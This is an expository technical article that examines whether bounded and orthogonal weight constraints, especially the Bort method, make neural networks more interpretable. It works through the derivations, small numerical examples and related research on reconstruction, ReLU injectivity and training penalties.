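# Orthogonality and norm bounds on neural-network weights as a route to interpretability

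## What are these constraints, and what kind of interpretability are they meant to give?

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of numbers called the weight matrix. Training adjusts these numbers, usually with a mild preference for small values but few other limits, to lower the error on the training data. Some researchers add constraints that limit the length of the matrix's rows, or that require its rows or its columns to be orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. These constraints were first used to aid training. Researchers later claimed that they also make a network easier to interpret, because a layer's output then indicates how well the input matches the weights, and because an observer can work back from the output to the input. *Bort* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), short for "bounded orthogonal constraint", makes this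 claim most directly.

### A layer and its neurons

A layer with n inputs and m outputs computes

σ(Wz + b).

Here z is the input, a list of n numbers, W is the weight matrix, with m rows and n columns, and b is a list of m biases. The nonlinearity σ acts on each output separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each row of W belongs to one output, and an output together with its row of weights makes up a neuron. A neuron computes its activation by taking the dot product of its weights w with z (multiplying matching entries and summing the results), adding its bias and applying σ. What the neuron detects depends on the dot product. Zhang and colleagues compare σ to a switch and the bias to a threshold, because together they determine which neurons stay at zero.

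Image networks also fit this description with a little rearrangement. A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters to every patch of an image, so if we flatten each patch into a list, each filter becomes a row of W. Zhang and colleagues treat both convolutional networks and vision transformers as stacks of such layers, with some operations in between that have no weights.

The dot product can also be expressed through lengths and an angle:

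w · z = ‖w‖ ‖z‖ cos θ.

The norm ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and θ is the angle between w and z. The cosine of θ is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It therefore measures how well the input matches the weights, regardless of either vector's length.

Limiting the length of weight vectors can keep a neuron from producing a large dot product just because its weights are large. Suppose the input is z = (3, 4), which has norm 5. Neuron A has weights (0.6, 0.8), which have norm 1 and point exactly along z, so its dot product with z is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Neuron B has weights (6, 0), which have norm 6 and a cosine of only 0.6 with z. Its dot product is 18, larger than A's even though its weights match z's direction less closely. If B's weights shrink to (1, 0), its dot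 product drops to 3, and the dot products rank the two neurons in the same order as the cosines.

### Five constraints on the weight matrix

Two of the constraints concern only the length of each individual row. Two others, WWᵀ = I and WᵀW = I, also concern angles. Here Wᵀ, the transpose, is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entry of WWᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of rows i and j of W, so WWᵀ = I means that every row has norm 1 and every pair of rows is at right angles. Such rows are called orthonormal. WᵀW = I means that the columns are orthonormal.

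The last constraint limits how much the layer as a whole can stretch its input. Every matrix acts as a rotation (perhaps with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values. If the largest singular value is at most 1, Wz is never longer than z.

| Constraint | Condition | Possible when | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
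| Bounded rows | every row has norm at most C | always | nothing about angles |
| Unit-norm rows | every row has norm exactly 1 | always | bounded rows, with C = 1 |
| Orthonormal rows | WWᵀ = I | m ≤ n | unit-norm rows; all singular values equal 1 |
| Orthonormal columns | WᵀW = I | m ≥ n | bounded rows, with C = 1; all singular values equal 1 |
| Bounded stretch | largest singular value at most 1 | always | bounded rows, with C = 1 |

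The shape conditions arise because a space of n dimensions has room for at most n directions at right angles to one another. The rows of W are m vectors in such a space, so they can be orthonormal only if m ≤ n. Likewise, the columns can be orthonormal only if n ≤ m. In a square matrix, each condition implies the other. The first layer of a small network that Zhang and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has eight filters of 5 × 5 pixels, so the matrix that acts on each patch is 8 × 25, and its rows can be orthonormal but its columns cannot. (A footnote in their paper gives "full row rank" as the condition for WᵀW = I, but the equation needs full column rank, and so at least as many outputs as inputs.) Mixed shapes can be handled by imposing whichever condition fits each matrix. *Unraveling the Mechanism of Drug Binding to SARS-CoV-2 RNA Pseudoknot* (2026), a molecular study that uses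 a neural network to find slow motions in a simulation, requires orthonormal columns for tall matrices and orthonormal rows for wide ones.

Most of the implications in the table do not hold in reverse. For example, if a layer has four neurons, all with weights (1, 0), then every row has norm 1, but the input (1, 0) becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), which is twice as long. Limiting each row's norm to 1 does not cap the stretch at 1, because the rows can all point in the same direction.

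If the columns of W are orthonormal, no row can have a norm above 1, but the rows may differ in length. Each of the n columns has squared norm 1, so the squares of all the entries in W add up to n, and the average squared norm of the m rows is n/m. In a layer with twice as many outputs as inputs, that average is one half, and individual rows may lie above or below it. Because WᵀW = I already implies a bound on the rows, Zhang and colleagues drop the separate bound and train for WᵀW = I alone.

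A matrix with orthonormal columns can still contain duplicate neurons. Take the 4 × 2 matrix with rows (½, ½), (½, −½), (½, ½) and (½, −½). Its columns have norm 1 and are at right angles, but the first and third neurons have the same weights, as do the second and fourth. Orthonormal rows would rule out such duplicates. A paper that reports "orthogonal weights" may have imposed either condition.

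### Explaining a network afterwards, or training it to be explainable

Most interpretability research is post hoc, meaning that researchers train a network in the usual way and then look for an explanation of what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, says that many of these methods assume a model's own representations are too entangled to read directly. The alternative is interpretability by design, which builds the network or its training so that less untangling is needed. The survey covers five such approaches. Three make the activations, weights or attention patterns sparse, and two replace the network's basic operations with others that are easier to inspect. None of the five bounds the norms of weight vectors or makes those vectors orthogonal, so the constraints in the table are peripheral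 to current work on interpretability by design.

Barez and colleagues also separate structural constraints from semantic ones. Their example of a semantic constraint is a concept bottleneck model, which has to route its computation through concepts that people chose beforehand. Norm bounds and orthogonality are structural because they restrict the geometry of the weights without specifying what the neurons will learn to detect.

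Unlike post-hoc explanation, designing a network to be interpretable may make it worse at its task, because the design is chosen before training. *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2019) starts from the observation that accuracy and interpretability usually conflict.

With weight constraints, the two approaches overlap in practice. A matrix with orthonormal columns doesn't explain anything by itself, so someone still has to run an explanation method on the trained network to get a picture or a list of scores. Zhang and colleagues apply several existing methods, and one of their own, to networks trained with and without the constraint. Any gain may come from the constraint, the explanation method, or the two together.

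### Attribution and reconstruction

The constraints are supposed to improve two things. One is attribution, which scores each element of the input by how much it contributed to an output. For one neuron before the nonlinearity, this is simple arithmetic. Neuron A above had a dot product of 5, of which 1.8 came from the first input and 3.2 from the second. Over many layers, there is no single obvious way to divide the output among the inputs, and researchers have devised several competing rules. When the input is an image, the scores form a saliency map. One of the oldest rules takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the output would change if the pixel changed slightly.

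Barez and colleagues list the known weaknesses of such maps. Different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some methods' results barely depend on the network's parameters. Even a good map shows only which inputs mattered, not how the network used them. Weight constraints address a narrower problem. Many methods treat a high activation as a sign that the input resembles the neuron's weights, but that reading can fail when the weight vector is long, as it does for neuron B.

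The other aim is reconstruction, which means estimating a layer's input from its output. The usual method multiplies each neuron's weight vector by that neuron's dot product and adds up the results. If s = Wz is the list of dot products, the estimate is Wᵀs. With the 4 × 2 matrix above and z = (3, 4), the dot products are 3.5, −0.5, 3.5 and −0.5, and the estimate is exactly (3, 4). This works for every input because WᵀW = I, so Wᵀs = WᵀWz = z. Orthonormal rows alone don't guarantee this. A layer with the single neuron (1, 0) satisfies WWᵀ = I, but from z = (3, 4) it computes only the number 3, so the estimate is (3, 0) and the second input is lost. Zhang and colleagues measure the error as the norm of the difference between the input and its estimate, divided by the norm of the input. Repeating the procedure layer by layer down to the pixels produces an image of what a set of activations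 retains of the input.

Zhang and colleagues define each aim formally. They call a neuron's weights comprehensible if the weights are a positive multiple of some meaningful pattern in the data. They call a network invertible if a backward procedure recovers each layer's input to within a fixed error. They derive the bound on row norms from comprehensibility and the orthonormal columns from invertibility. They note that many authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and they prefer "explainability" for their own aim of exposing how internal quantities arise.

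Even if the constraints work as intended, they provide only a modest kind of interpretability. They clarify how a layer's output relates to its input and weights, but they don't identify what a neuron detects or guarantee that what it detects has a name. For example, a neuron whose weights blend the patterns of two unrelated objects can have norm exactly 1, and its activation will then measure how closely the input matches that blend.

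### Where the constraints came from

Deep learning first adopted both kinds of constraint to improve training. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton and colleagues (2012) used the bounded-rows constraint, which sets an upper limit on the norm of each hidden neuron's incoming weights, rather than the common penalty on the squared length of all the weights together. They used it to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit its training examples better than new ones, and combined it with dropout, the random omission of neurons during training.

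Researchers first used orthogonality to choose a network's starting weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) proposed random orthogonal matrices for this. They made learning time independent of depth in deep linear networks, and they let gradients pass back through the layers of nonlinear networks almost undistorted. The weights had to be orthogonal only at the start of training. Researchers on recurrent networks, which apply one square matrix repeatedly as they move through a sequence, used orthogonal matrices to stop gradients from vanishing or exploding.

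Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Orthogonal Weight Normalization*, extended the idea to the rectangular weight matrices of ordinary feedforward networks, keeping their rows orthonormal throughout training. They proved that if a layer's inputs have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation, its outputs before the bias and nonlinearity do too, which helps keep activations stable from one layer to the next. They also argued that the constraint helps prevent overfitting by giving the weights less freedom. A matrix with m orthonormal rows must satisfy m(m + 1)/2 equations, so the 200 weights of an 8 × 25 matrix must satisfy 36. Neurons with orthogonal weights also cannot duplicate one another, which removes one form of redundancy. Huang and colleagues justified the constraint on grounds of stability and accuracy, and warned that the loss of freedom could hurt a network that was not deep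 enough.

Two years later, Yang and colleagues used orthogonality to make small additive models easier to interpret. Such a model predicts with a sum of curves, each a function of one weighted combination of the inputs. They made the combinations orthogonal so that a reader could tell their effects apart. They write the condition as WᵀW = I, with each combination stored as a column of W. If W is instead written with one row per neuron, this is again the condition that the rows are orthonormal. *Bort*, by Zhang and colleagues, appeared in 2022 and at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. It proposes a constraint for feedforward networks in general, including large image classifiers, and applies it to the columns rather than the rows, as exact reconstruction requires.

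The RNA study of 2026 still imposes orthogonality for the older purpose of stabilising training, while *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies an orthogonality penalty to sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

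## Why would bounded, orthogonal weights be easier to interpret?

Earlier interpretability research often read a high activation as a sign of a close match and reconstructed inputs by adding up weight vectors. Zhang and colleagues designed their constraint, Bort, to justify both habits, and their derivation is meant to show that each follows from a condition on W.

One small matrix is enough to test the derivation. It has three neurons and two inputs, and its rows are

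w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 0.6), w₃ = (0, 0.8).

The columns of W are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). They have norm 1 and are orthogonal, so WᵀW = I, and no row has norm greater than 1. The matrix meets both of Bort's conditions exactly. It is not from the paper, and the objections it illustrates are inferences from the paper's definitions, not published findings.

### From a norm bound to a "comprehensible" neuron

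The forward half of the argument rests on the definition of comprehensibility. In symbols, a weight vector w is comprehensible if

w = kz for some number k > 0 and some pattern z in ℤ,

where ℤ is "the set of semantic data patterns".

To get from this definition to a norm bound, Zhang and colleagues observe that the nonlinearity preserves order, so a higher activation indicates a larger dot product s = w · z. Since a long w can also produce a large dot product, they require every row to have norm at most a constant C. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, s is then at most C‖z‖, and it can reach this maximum only when w = kz for some non-negative k, which is the relation in the definition. They conclude that the norm bound makes a large activation a sign of high similarity, and they call it a sufficient condition for comprehensibility. An appendix describes the aim as aligning the dot product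 with cosine similarity.

The inequality is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because comprehensibility depends only on the direction of w and the bound restricts only its length. Suppose that C = 1 and the meaningful patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weight vector (0.6, −0.8) has norm 1, so it satisfies the bound, but it is not comprehensible because it is not a multiple of either pattern. Meanwhile, (100, 0) exceeds the bound and is still comprehensible, because the definition allows any positive k.

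### What a ceiling on the norm guarantees

That leaves the weaker claim, that a large activation indicates a close match. Here is how the three neurons respond to z = (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1:

| Neuron | Norm of weights | Cosine with z | Dot product with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2: (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 3: (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The weight vectors of neurons 2 and 3 point in the same direction, so they match the input equally well, and both match it better than neuron 1's does. But because the vectors differ in length, neuron 3 has a larger dot product with the input than neuron 1, while neuron 2 has a smaller one. An upper bound on length still allows such differences. Dot products rank neurons by cosine on every input only if all the weight vectors have the same length.

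An upper bound C on the weight norm still guarantees a minimum cosine between the weights and the input when their dot product s is positive. The cosine equals s / (‖w‖‖z‖), and ‖w‖ is at most C, so the cosine is at least s / (C‖z‖). With C = 1 and an input of norm 1, a dot product of 0.9 guarantees a cosine of at least 0.9. Neuron 2's dot product of 0.48 guarantees a cosine of only at least 0.48, although the true cosine is 0.8. An activation near its maximum possible value therefore implies a close match, but a low activation doesn't rule one out. Without a bound, even a high activation wouldn't guarantee a close match, which is probably the best argument for bounding the weights.

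Orthonormal columns limit how often the guarantee is useful. If WᵀW = I, then Wz has the same length as z, so the squares of all m dot products add up to ‖z‖². In a layer with 1,000 outputs and an input of norm 1, the root-mean-square dot product is about 0.03, and a neuron at that level is only guaranteed a cosine of at least 0.03. The guarantee becomes informative when a few neurons account for most of the sum of squares.

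Inputs to a layer also vary in norm, which the argument treats as constant. Doubling z to (1.2, 1.6) doubles all three dot products and leaves the cosines unchanged. This doesn't affect a comparison of neurons on one input, but it can mislead someone looking for the images that activate one neuron most, because the inputs with the largest norm may rank above the closest matches. Biases, by contrast, preserve a single neuron's ranking of inputs but can change the ranking of neurons. For example, a bias of −0.1 on neuron 3 lowers its value from 0.64 to 0.54, below neuron 1.

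The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality identifies the weights that would maximise a dot product, but training adjusts the weights to lower the classification error. Zhang and colleagues want w to be proportional to the pattern it encodes "when training converges", but their objective does not reward proportionality. A neuron may reduce the error most by responding moderately to many inputs, or by responding to the difference between two patterns.

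Maximising activations would not produce semantic patterns. A neuron receives many inputs, and its weight vector w cannot be proportional to all of them. Its average dot product over the data is w · z̄, where z̄ is the average input. If the norm of w is bounded, this average is highest when w points along z̄, so if every neuron in a layer maximised it, they would all learn the same blurred mean. A norm bound alone does not push weights to align with individual inputs, though some other designs build a pressure towards alignment into the network's operations.

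### Which patterns count as semantic?

Zhang and colleagues do not specify the set ℤ. If it contains every vector, every neuron with non-zero weights counts as comprehensible. If it contains only the training inputs, a neuron is comprehensible only when its weights match one of those inputs up to scale. The definition connects neurons to meaning only through the choice of ℤ, and neither orthogonality nor the norm bound helps to make that choice.

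The most literal reading of "data patterns" is that ℤ contains inputs the layer could actually receive. A layer that takes its input from ReLUs receives no negative numbers, so if every row of W is a positive multiple of a possible input, W has no negative entries. The dot product of any two different columns is then a sum of products that are each zero or positive. WᵀW = I requires this sum to be zero, so every product must be zero. This means no row can have non-zero entries in two columns, so each neuron can use at most one input, which would be an odd restriction.

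The worked matrix has this form. Neuron 1 copies the first input, while neurons 2 and 3 copy the second at 60 and 80 per cent of its size. Layers of this form cannot combine two inputs, so a useful network with exactly orthonormal columns must contain neurons that don't meet the literal definition. A broader ℤ could include contrasts, such as brightness in one place and darkness in another. Negative weights would then be acceptable, but someone would still have to decide which contrasts are meaningful.

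### From reconstruction error to orthonormal columns

The backward half of the argument is stronger. Zhang and colleagues require a backward operation to recover each layer's input with an error of at most ε, but they set no limit on ε. If a layer's inputs have norm at most 10, an operation that always returns zero meets the requirement with ε = 10. Invertibility in this sense is useful only when ε is small, so the argument depends on how small the constraint makes ε.

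The derivation takes the transpose as the backward operation, so the estimate is Wᵀs = WᵀWz. The average squared error is then

E‖z − WᵀWz‖²,

where E stands for the average over the data. Treating the product WᵀW as the variable, Zhang and colleagues differentiate the error and set the result to zero:

2 E[zzᵀ] (WᵀW − I) = 0.

The factor E[zzᵀ] is a table of the average product of each pair of inputs, and it is the only part of the equation that depends on the data. The paper drops this factor so that invertibility holds for any data, which leaves WᵀW = I.

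The worked matrix confirms the result. For z = (0.6, 0.8), the dot products are s = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The first entry of Wᵀs is 0.6 and the second is 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.8, so the reconstruction is exact even though the same dot products rank the neurons wrongly. Reconstruction uses the neurons jointly, so neuron 2's short weight vector does no harm as long as neuron 3 makes up the difference.

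This reconstruction cost is older than Bort. Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, used it in independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding features in unlabelled data. They proved that if the data are white, meaning that the inputs have mean zero, equal variance of 1 and no correlation, then minimising the reconstruction error is equivalent to minimising

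‖WᵀW − I‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Bort penalises the same quantity during training. Seen this way, dropping the data factor amounts to assuming white inputs, since for white data E[zzᵀ] = I. That is an inference from the two papers together, and the assumption is unrealistic for a layer inside a network. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their means are positive unless they are always zero, and neighbouring parts of an image tend to resemble one another.

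The difference doesn't matter when W is exactly orthonormal, because every input is then reconstructed exactly. It matters when W is only approximately orthonormal, because the penalty weights all input directions equally, including those the data rarely take. Le and colleagues compared standard ICA, which has a hard orthonormality constraint, with their version, which computes the reconstruction error on the data, using 20,000 natural-image patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Standard ICA learned noisy filters from both the raw patches and approximately whitened ones, while their version learned structured filters from both.

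Orthonormal columns are also more than invertibility requires, because the definition allows any backward operation. Multiply the second and third rows of the worked matrix by 5, so that they become (0, 3) and (0, 4). The dot products with (0.6, 0.8) are now (0.6, 2.4, 3.2), and the transpose returns (0.6, 20), which is badly wrong. But 20 divided by 25, the squared norm of the second column, is 0.8. More generally, the formula

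(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀs

recovers z exactly whenever no column of W is a combination of the others. An ordinary matrix with at least as many rows as columns will usually meet that condition. Orthogonality therefore doesn't preserve information that such a matrix would lose. A comparison that applies Wᵀ to both an orthogonal and an ordinary network partly tests whether the transpose suits each network, and only partly how much each layer retains.

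Still, having the transpose as the inverse is useful. Standard methods for tracing activations back to pixels already use the transpose, and if WᵀW = I, multiplying by it never lengthens a vector. If the backward step through the nonlinearity doesn't lengthen vectors either, the total error is at most the sum of the errors introduced at each layer, so an error of at most ε per layer gives at most 10ε after ten layers. If the weight matrices instead have very unequal singular values, their exact inverses can enlarge the error at every layer.

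### Tall, wide and square matrices

Bort's two aims come apart depending on whether a layer has more outputs than inputs. Suppose the relevant orthogonality condition holds exactly and the nonlinearity is absent:

| Shape of W | What is orthonormal | Do dot products rank neurons by cosine? | What Wᵀs returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall: more outputs than inputs | columns | only if all rows have norm √(n/m) | the whole input |
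| Wide: fewer outputs than inputs | rows | yes | the part of the input that lies in the span of the rows |
| Square | rows and columns | yes | the whole input |

The exception for tall matrices can occur. Massart's *Orthogonal regularizers in deep learning* gives an example of a 2 × 3 matrix whose columns have equal norms and are 120 degrees apart. Its transpose is a layer with three neurons and two inputs, in which every row has norm √(2/3), about 0.82, and the columns are orthonormal. This layer ranks its neurons by cosine and reconstructs every input. Both this matrix and the one in the worked example satisfy WᵀW = I, so the condition doesn't guarantee a layer like this one.

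For a wide matrix WᵀW = I is impossible, so the question is what happens when training penalises deviations from it anyway. Massart answers this with an identity. In the notation used here, with m rows and n columns,

‖WᵀW − I‖² = ‖WWᵀ − I‖² + n − m.

The two penalties differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient. Penalizing the columns of a wide matrix therefore pushes it towards orthonormal rows. Le and colleagues had proved the same equivalence for their feature-learning problem. For the 8 × 25 matrix in the first layer of the digit network, the column penalty has a minimum of 17, which it reaches when the eight rows are orthonormal.

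So in a wide layer, Bort's penalty pushes the rows towards equal norms, which the boundedness argument needed but did not secure. However, the layer cannot achieve the exact reconstruction that the derivation promises. For example, the transpose of the worked matrix has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which both have norm 1 and are at right angles. For the input (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot products with these rows are 0.6 and 0.48, so the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.288, 0.384). The error has norm 0.64, compared with 1 for the input. It lies entirely along (0, 0.8, −0.6), a direction at right angles to both rows, so the layer does not respond to it.

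How much a wide layer loses depends on where its rows point. For white inputs, it retains a fraction m/n of the squared length on average. For other data, it could retain more if its rows covered the directions in which the inputs are largest on average. Minimising the original error, with the data factor left in, would select exactly those directions. This is closely related to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Zhang and colleagues say that Bort networks share the properties of principal component analysis "to some extent". Both use perpendicular directions, but without the data factor the penalty no longer favours one set of them over another, so any preference has to come from the classification loss.

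Most of the weight matrices in the networks that Zhang and colleagues designed for their visualisations are wide. Massart flattens each convolutional filter into a row, with one entry for each filter position in each input channel. Flattened this way, the five convolutional layers of the digit network have matrices of 8 × 25, 24 × 32, 288 × 384, 864 × 1,152 and 2,592 × 7,776, all of which are too wide to satisfy WᵀW = I. Of the twelve layers in the larger network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, eight are wide and four are square.

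Overlapping patches can reduce this loss of information, because a pixel that appears in several patches can affect the output through each of them. The patches in the second layer of the digit network don't overlap, because its filters cover 2 × 2 positions and move two positions at a time. Each block of 32 numbers affects the rest of the network only through 24 outputs, so at least eight dimensions of every block are lost, whatever the weights.

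Zhang and colleagues found that Bort did not clearly improve all of the larger network's saliency maps. They suggested that the network was too narrow for WᵀW = I to have a solution, and proposed adding channels. But the digit network is also too narrow by the same count, and they reported clearer improvements there, so width alone can't explain the difference.

### What the nonlinearity removes

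Everything so far concerns s, the dot products before the bias and nonlinearity are applied. Invertibility is defined in terms of the layer's output, after both are applied, and the derivation substitutes s for that output without accounting for either.

A ReLU layer can lose information about its input even when WᵀW = I holds exactly. With no bias and the input z = (−0.6, 0.8), the matrix in the worked example gives the dot products (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64), from which Wᵀ would recover the input exactly. ReLU replaces the first dot product with zero, so the transpose returns (0, 0.8) instead. No other backward operation can reliably recover the input either, because the layer gives the same output for every input with a negative first entry and 0.8 as its second, including (−0.1, 0.8) and (−5, 0.8).

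*Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) gives a condition for a ReLU layer to be injective, meaning that no two inputs give the same output, so the output determines the input. A neuron is active for an input if the dot product of its weights with the input reaches the threshold set by its bias. If the possible inputs form an open or strictly convex set, such as a solid ball, the layer is injective exactly when the weights of the active neurons span the whole input space for every input, meaning that every vector in the space is some combination of those weights. For the input (−0.6, 0.8), the active neurons are 2 and 3, and their weights span only the vertical axis, not the whole plane.

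A layer without biases therefore needs at least 2n neurons to be injective on all inputs, because for almost any z, the neurons active for z and those active for −z form two separate groups, and each group has to span n dimensions. The worked matrix has three neurons but would need four. A layer with weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all divided by √2 to keep the columns orthonormal, has enough. For the input (−0.6, 0.8), the second and third neurons are active, and the transpose returns (−0.3, 0.4). Doubling this recovers the input exactly. The layer works because its neurons come in opposite pairs, which orthonormal columns alone do not require.

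In practice, a limited range of inputs can also keep a layer from losing information. If the worked matrix belongs to a layer that has no biases and receives only non-negative numbers, all three neurons reach their thresholds for every input, and the layer loses nothing. Haider and colleagues prove that a layer whose active neurons always span the space keeps that property if the set of inputs shrinks or the thresholds fall. Either change can be made whether or not W is orthogonal. Multiplying a neuron's weights and threshold by the same positive number leaves its active inputs unchanged, so Haider and colleagues can treat every row as having norm 1, and a bound on row norms has no bearing on whether a ReLU layer can be inverted.

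Biases can also make the transpose reconstruct the input incorrectly even when the layer has lost no information. Suppose all three neurons of the worked matrix have a bias of −0.5 and the input is (0.6, 0.8). After the ReLU, the outputs are (0.1, 0, 0.14). Neuron 2 is inactive, but the weights of neurons 1 and 3 still span the plane. Applying the transpose to these outputs gives (0.1, 0.112). Adding 0.5 back to the two active neurons first gives (0.6, 0.512). The second entry is still too small because the matrix formed by the two remaining rows does not have orthonormal columns. Dividing neuron 3's restored value of 0.64 by its weight of 0.8 gives the correct entry, 0.8. Haider and colleagues derive general formulas of this kind, with a different linear inverse for each set of active neurons.

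Zhang and colleagues make their pictures with guided backpropagation, an existing method that works down through the layers. At each ReLU, it passes a value back only if the value is positive and the neuron was active when the network processed the original image. It doesn't restore what the ReLU deleted. Even when the backward pass starts from only a few high-level activations, it uses the stored record of active neurons at every lower layer, so the picture may contain detail from the image that those few activations don't hold.

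### Rotations and the choice of directions

Suppose a layer satisfies WᵀW = I. Let Q be any orthogonal m × m matrix, meaning a rotation of the output space, possibly with a reflection. Replacing W with QW gives

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW = I.

Multiplying W by an orthogonal matrix Q gives a matrix QW that meets the constraint exactly as well as W, but each of its neurons is a blend of W's neurons. So even if some W has meaningful rows, the constraint can't be used to distinguish it from its rotations. The same holds if the constraint is that the rows are orthonormal, since QW(QW)ᵀ = QWWᵀQᵀ = I.

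Rotating neurons in the worked matrix changes their weights but keeps reconstruction perfect. One rotation of neurons 2 and 3 turns (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8) into (0, 1) and (0, 0), which leaves one neuron at full length and the other with only zero weights. Le and colleagues warned that their own method could produce such empty rows, because a subset of the features can achieve perfect reconstruction alone, and they added a separate constraint on the norms to prevent this. A further rotation by 45 degrees replaces the neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the two inputs stood for unrelated properties, each neuron would detect one property before this rotation and a mix of both after it.

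These rotations matter during training because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If ReLUs follow the layer, rotating its weights changes what the network computes, so the classification loss may be lower for some rotations than for others. Any such difference comes from the task and the nonlinearity.

An experiment on image classifiers supports the distinction between preserving information and having meaningful neurons. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues counted how many distinct visual concepts matched individual units in a layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they had trained to recognise places. They then applied random orthogonal matrices to that layer's outputs. This does not change the layer's discriminative power, because the next layer can undo a rotation Q by applying Qᵀ first. But fewer concepts matched single units after rotation, according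 to the journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). The journal version also reports that Bau and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from rotated units by retraining the upper layers of an AlexNet. Its accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent with the original units and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones.

These networks had not trained under an orthogonality constraint, and the rotation came after the nonlinearity, so the experiment is not a direct test of Bort. But it shows that a change that preserves lengths, angles and information can still make single units harder to interpret. In the rotation tests of *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), however, the number of interpretable units stayed constant for one output of a modified ResNet-50 and rose for ConvNeXt, a more recent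 convolutional network. The models with no activation function at that point also had far fewer units that matched a concept before rotation. That fits the idea that a nonlinearity acting on each unit separately makes the individual units special.

Independent component analysis handles the problem with a term that Bort's objective lacks, a sparsity penalty that is low when only a few features respond to each input. Le and colleagues describe orthonormality as a safeguard against degenerate solutions, such as features that are zero or identical, and the method uses the penalty to choose among the remaining solutions. Unlike the reconstruction error, the penalty changes under rotation. For the input (1, 0), the neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1) give outputs whose absolute values add up to 1, while the pair at 45 degrees gives 1.41. A penalty on that total therefore favours the first pair for this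 input, although both pairs reconstruct it exactly.

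## How are the constraints enforced during training?

Training has to lower the classification error while keeping W on or near the allowed set. Bort uses a soft penalty, a term added to the loss that grows as W gets further from orthogonal. A hard method instead keeps W on the allowed set at every step.

### Bort's penalty and what it does to singular values

For each layer, Zhang and colleagues add λ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the classification loss L, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate α subtracts α∇L from W. Bort subtracts a second term as well:

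W ← W − α∇L − αλ(WWᵀW − W).

(The exact gradient of the penalty has a factor of 4, which they drop, so the λ in the update is four times the λ in the loss.)

To see what the second term does, write W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations, possibly with reflections, and Σ holds the singular values. Then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, so the term leaves U and V unchanged and moves each singular value σ separately:

σ ← σ − αλ(σ³ − σ).

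Values above 1 shrink and values between 0 and 1 grow. Weight decay, the usual penalty on the size of the weights, subtracts a multiple of W itself and so pulls every singular value towards 0. With αλ = 0.1 for both, one step has these effects:

| Singular value before | After Bort's term | After weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3125 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5375 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

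The last row shows that the penalty cannot restore a direction that W has lost completely; only the gradient of the classification loss can.

When a singular value is near 1, each step multiplies its deviation from 1 by about 1 − 2αλ. For their small networks, Zhang and colleagues set α = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, so αλ = 0.001 and the deviation would halve about every 350 steps if the classification loss did not counteract the penalty. These formulas hold for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale each weight's gradient separately, and if the penalty's gradient is rescaled this way, the penalty no longer acts on each singular value independently.

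The classification loss also affects W, so W settles where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel. For example, if λ = 0.1 and increasing one singular value lowers the loss at a rate of 0.02 per unit, that singular value settles at about 1.09. Any finite λ allows this kind of compromise, which is the main problem with Zhang and colleagues' argument that orthogonality will hold at convergence if λ is large enough. They reason that the penalty is convex in WᵀW, but training adjusts W, and the penalty is not convex in W. For a single weight w, (w² − 1)² has minima at 1 and −1 with a peak between them.

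Raising λ narrows the gap but makes training harder. Leimkuhler, Pouchon and colleagues (2020), in *Constraint-Based Regularization of Neural Networks*, describe a hard constraint as the limit of an ever stronger penalty, and warn that strong penalties restrict the step size at which training stays stable. This is because, by Bort's formula, a singular value slightly off 1 overshoots to a larger deviation on the other side if αλ exceeds 1, so λ = 100 would require a learning rate α below 0.01.

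Weight decay also shifts the resting point, and Zhang and colleagues use it together with Bort. If λ_wd is the weight-decay coefficient, the two pulls cancel at

σ = √(1 − λ_wd/λ).

Their small networks have λ_wd = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, which gives 0.95. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet with stochastic gradient descent, the coefficients give 0.89. One recipe, which uses the LAMB optimiser, sets the weight-decay coefficient to 100 times λ. If both terms acted directly on the weights in that recipe, together they would pull every positive singular value towards 0.

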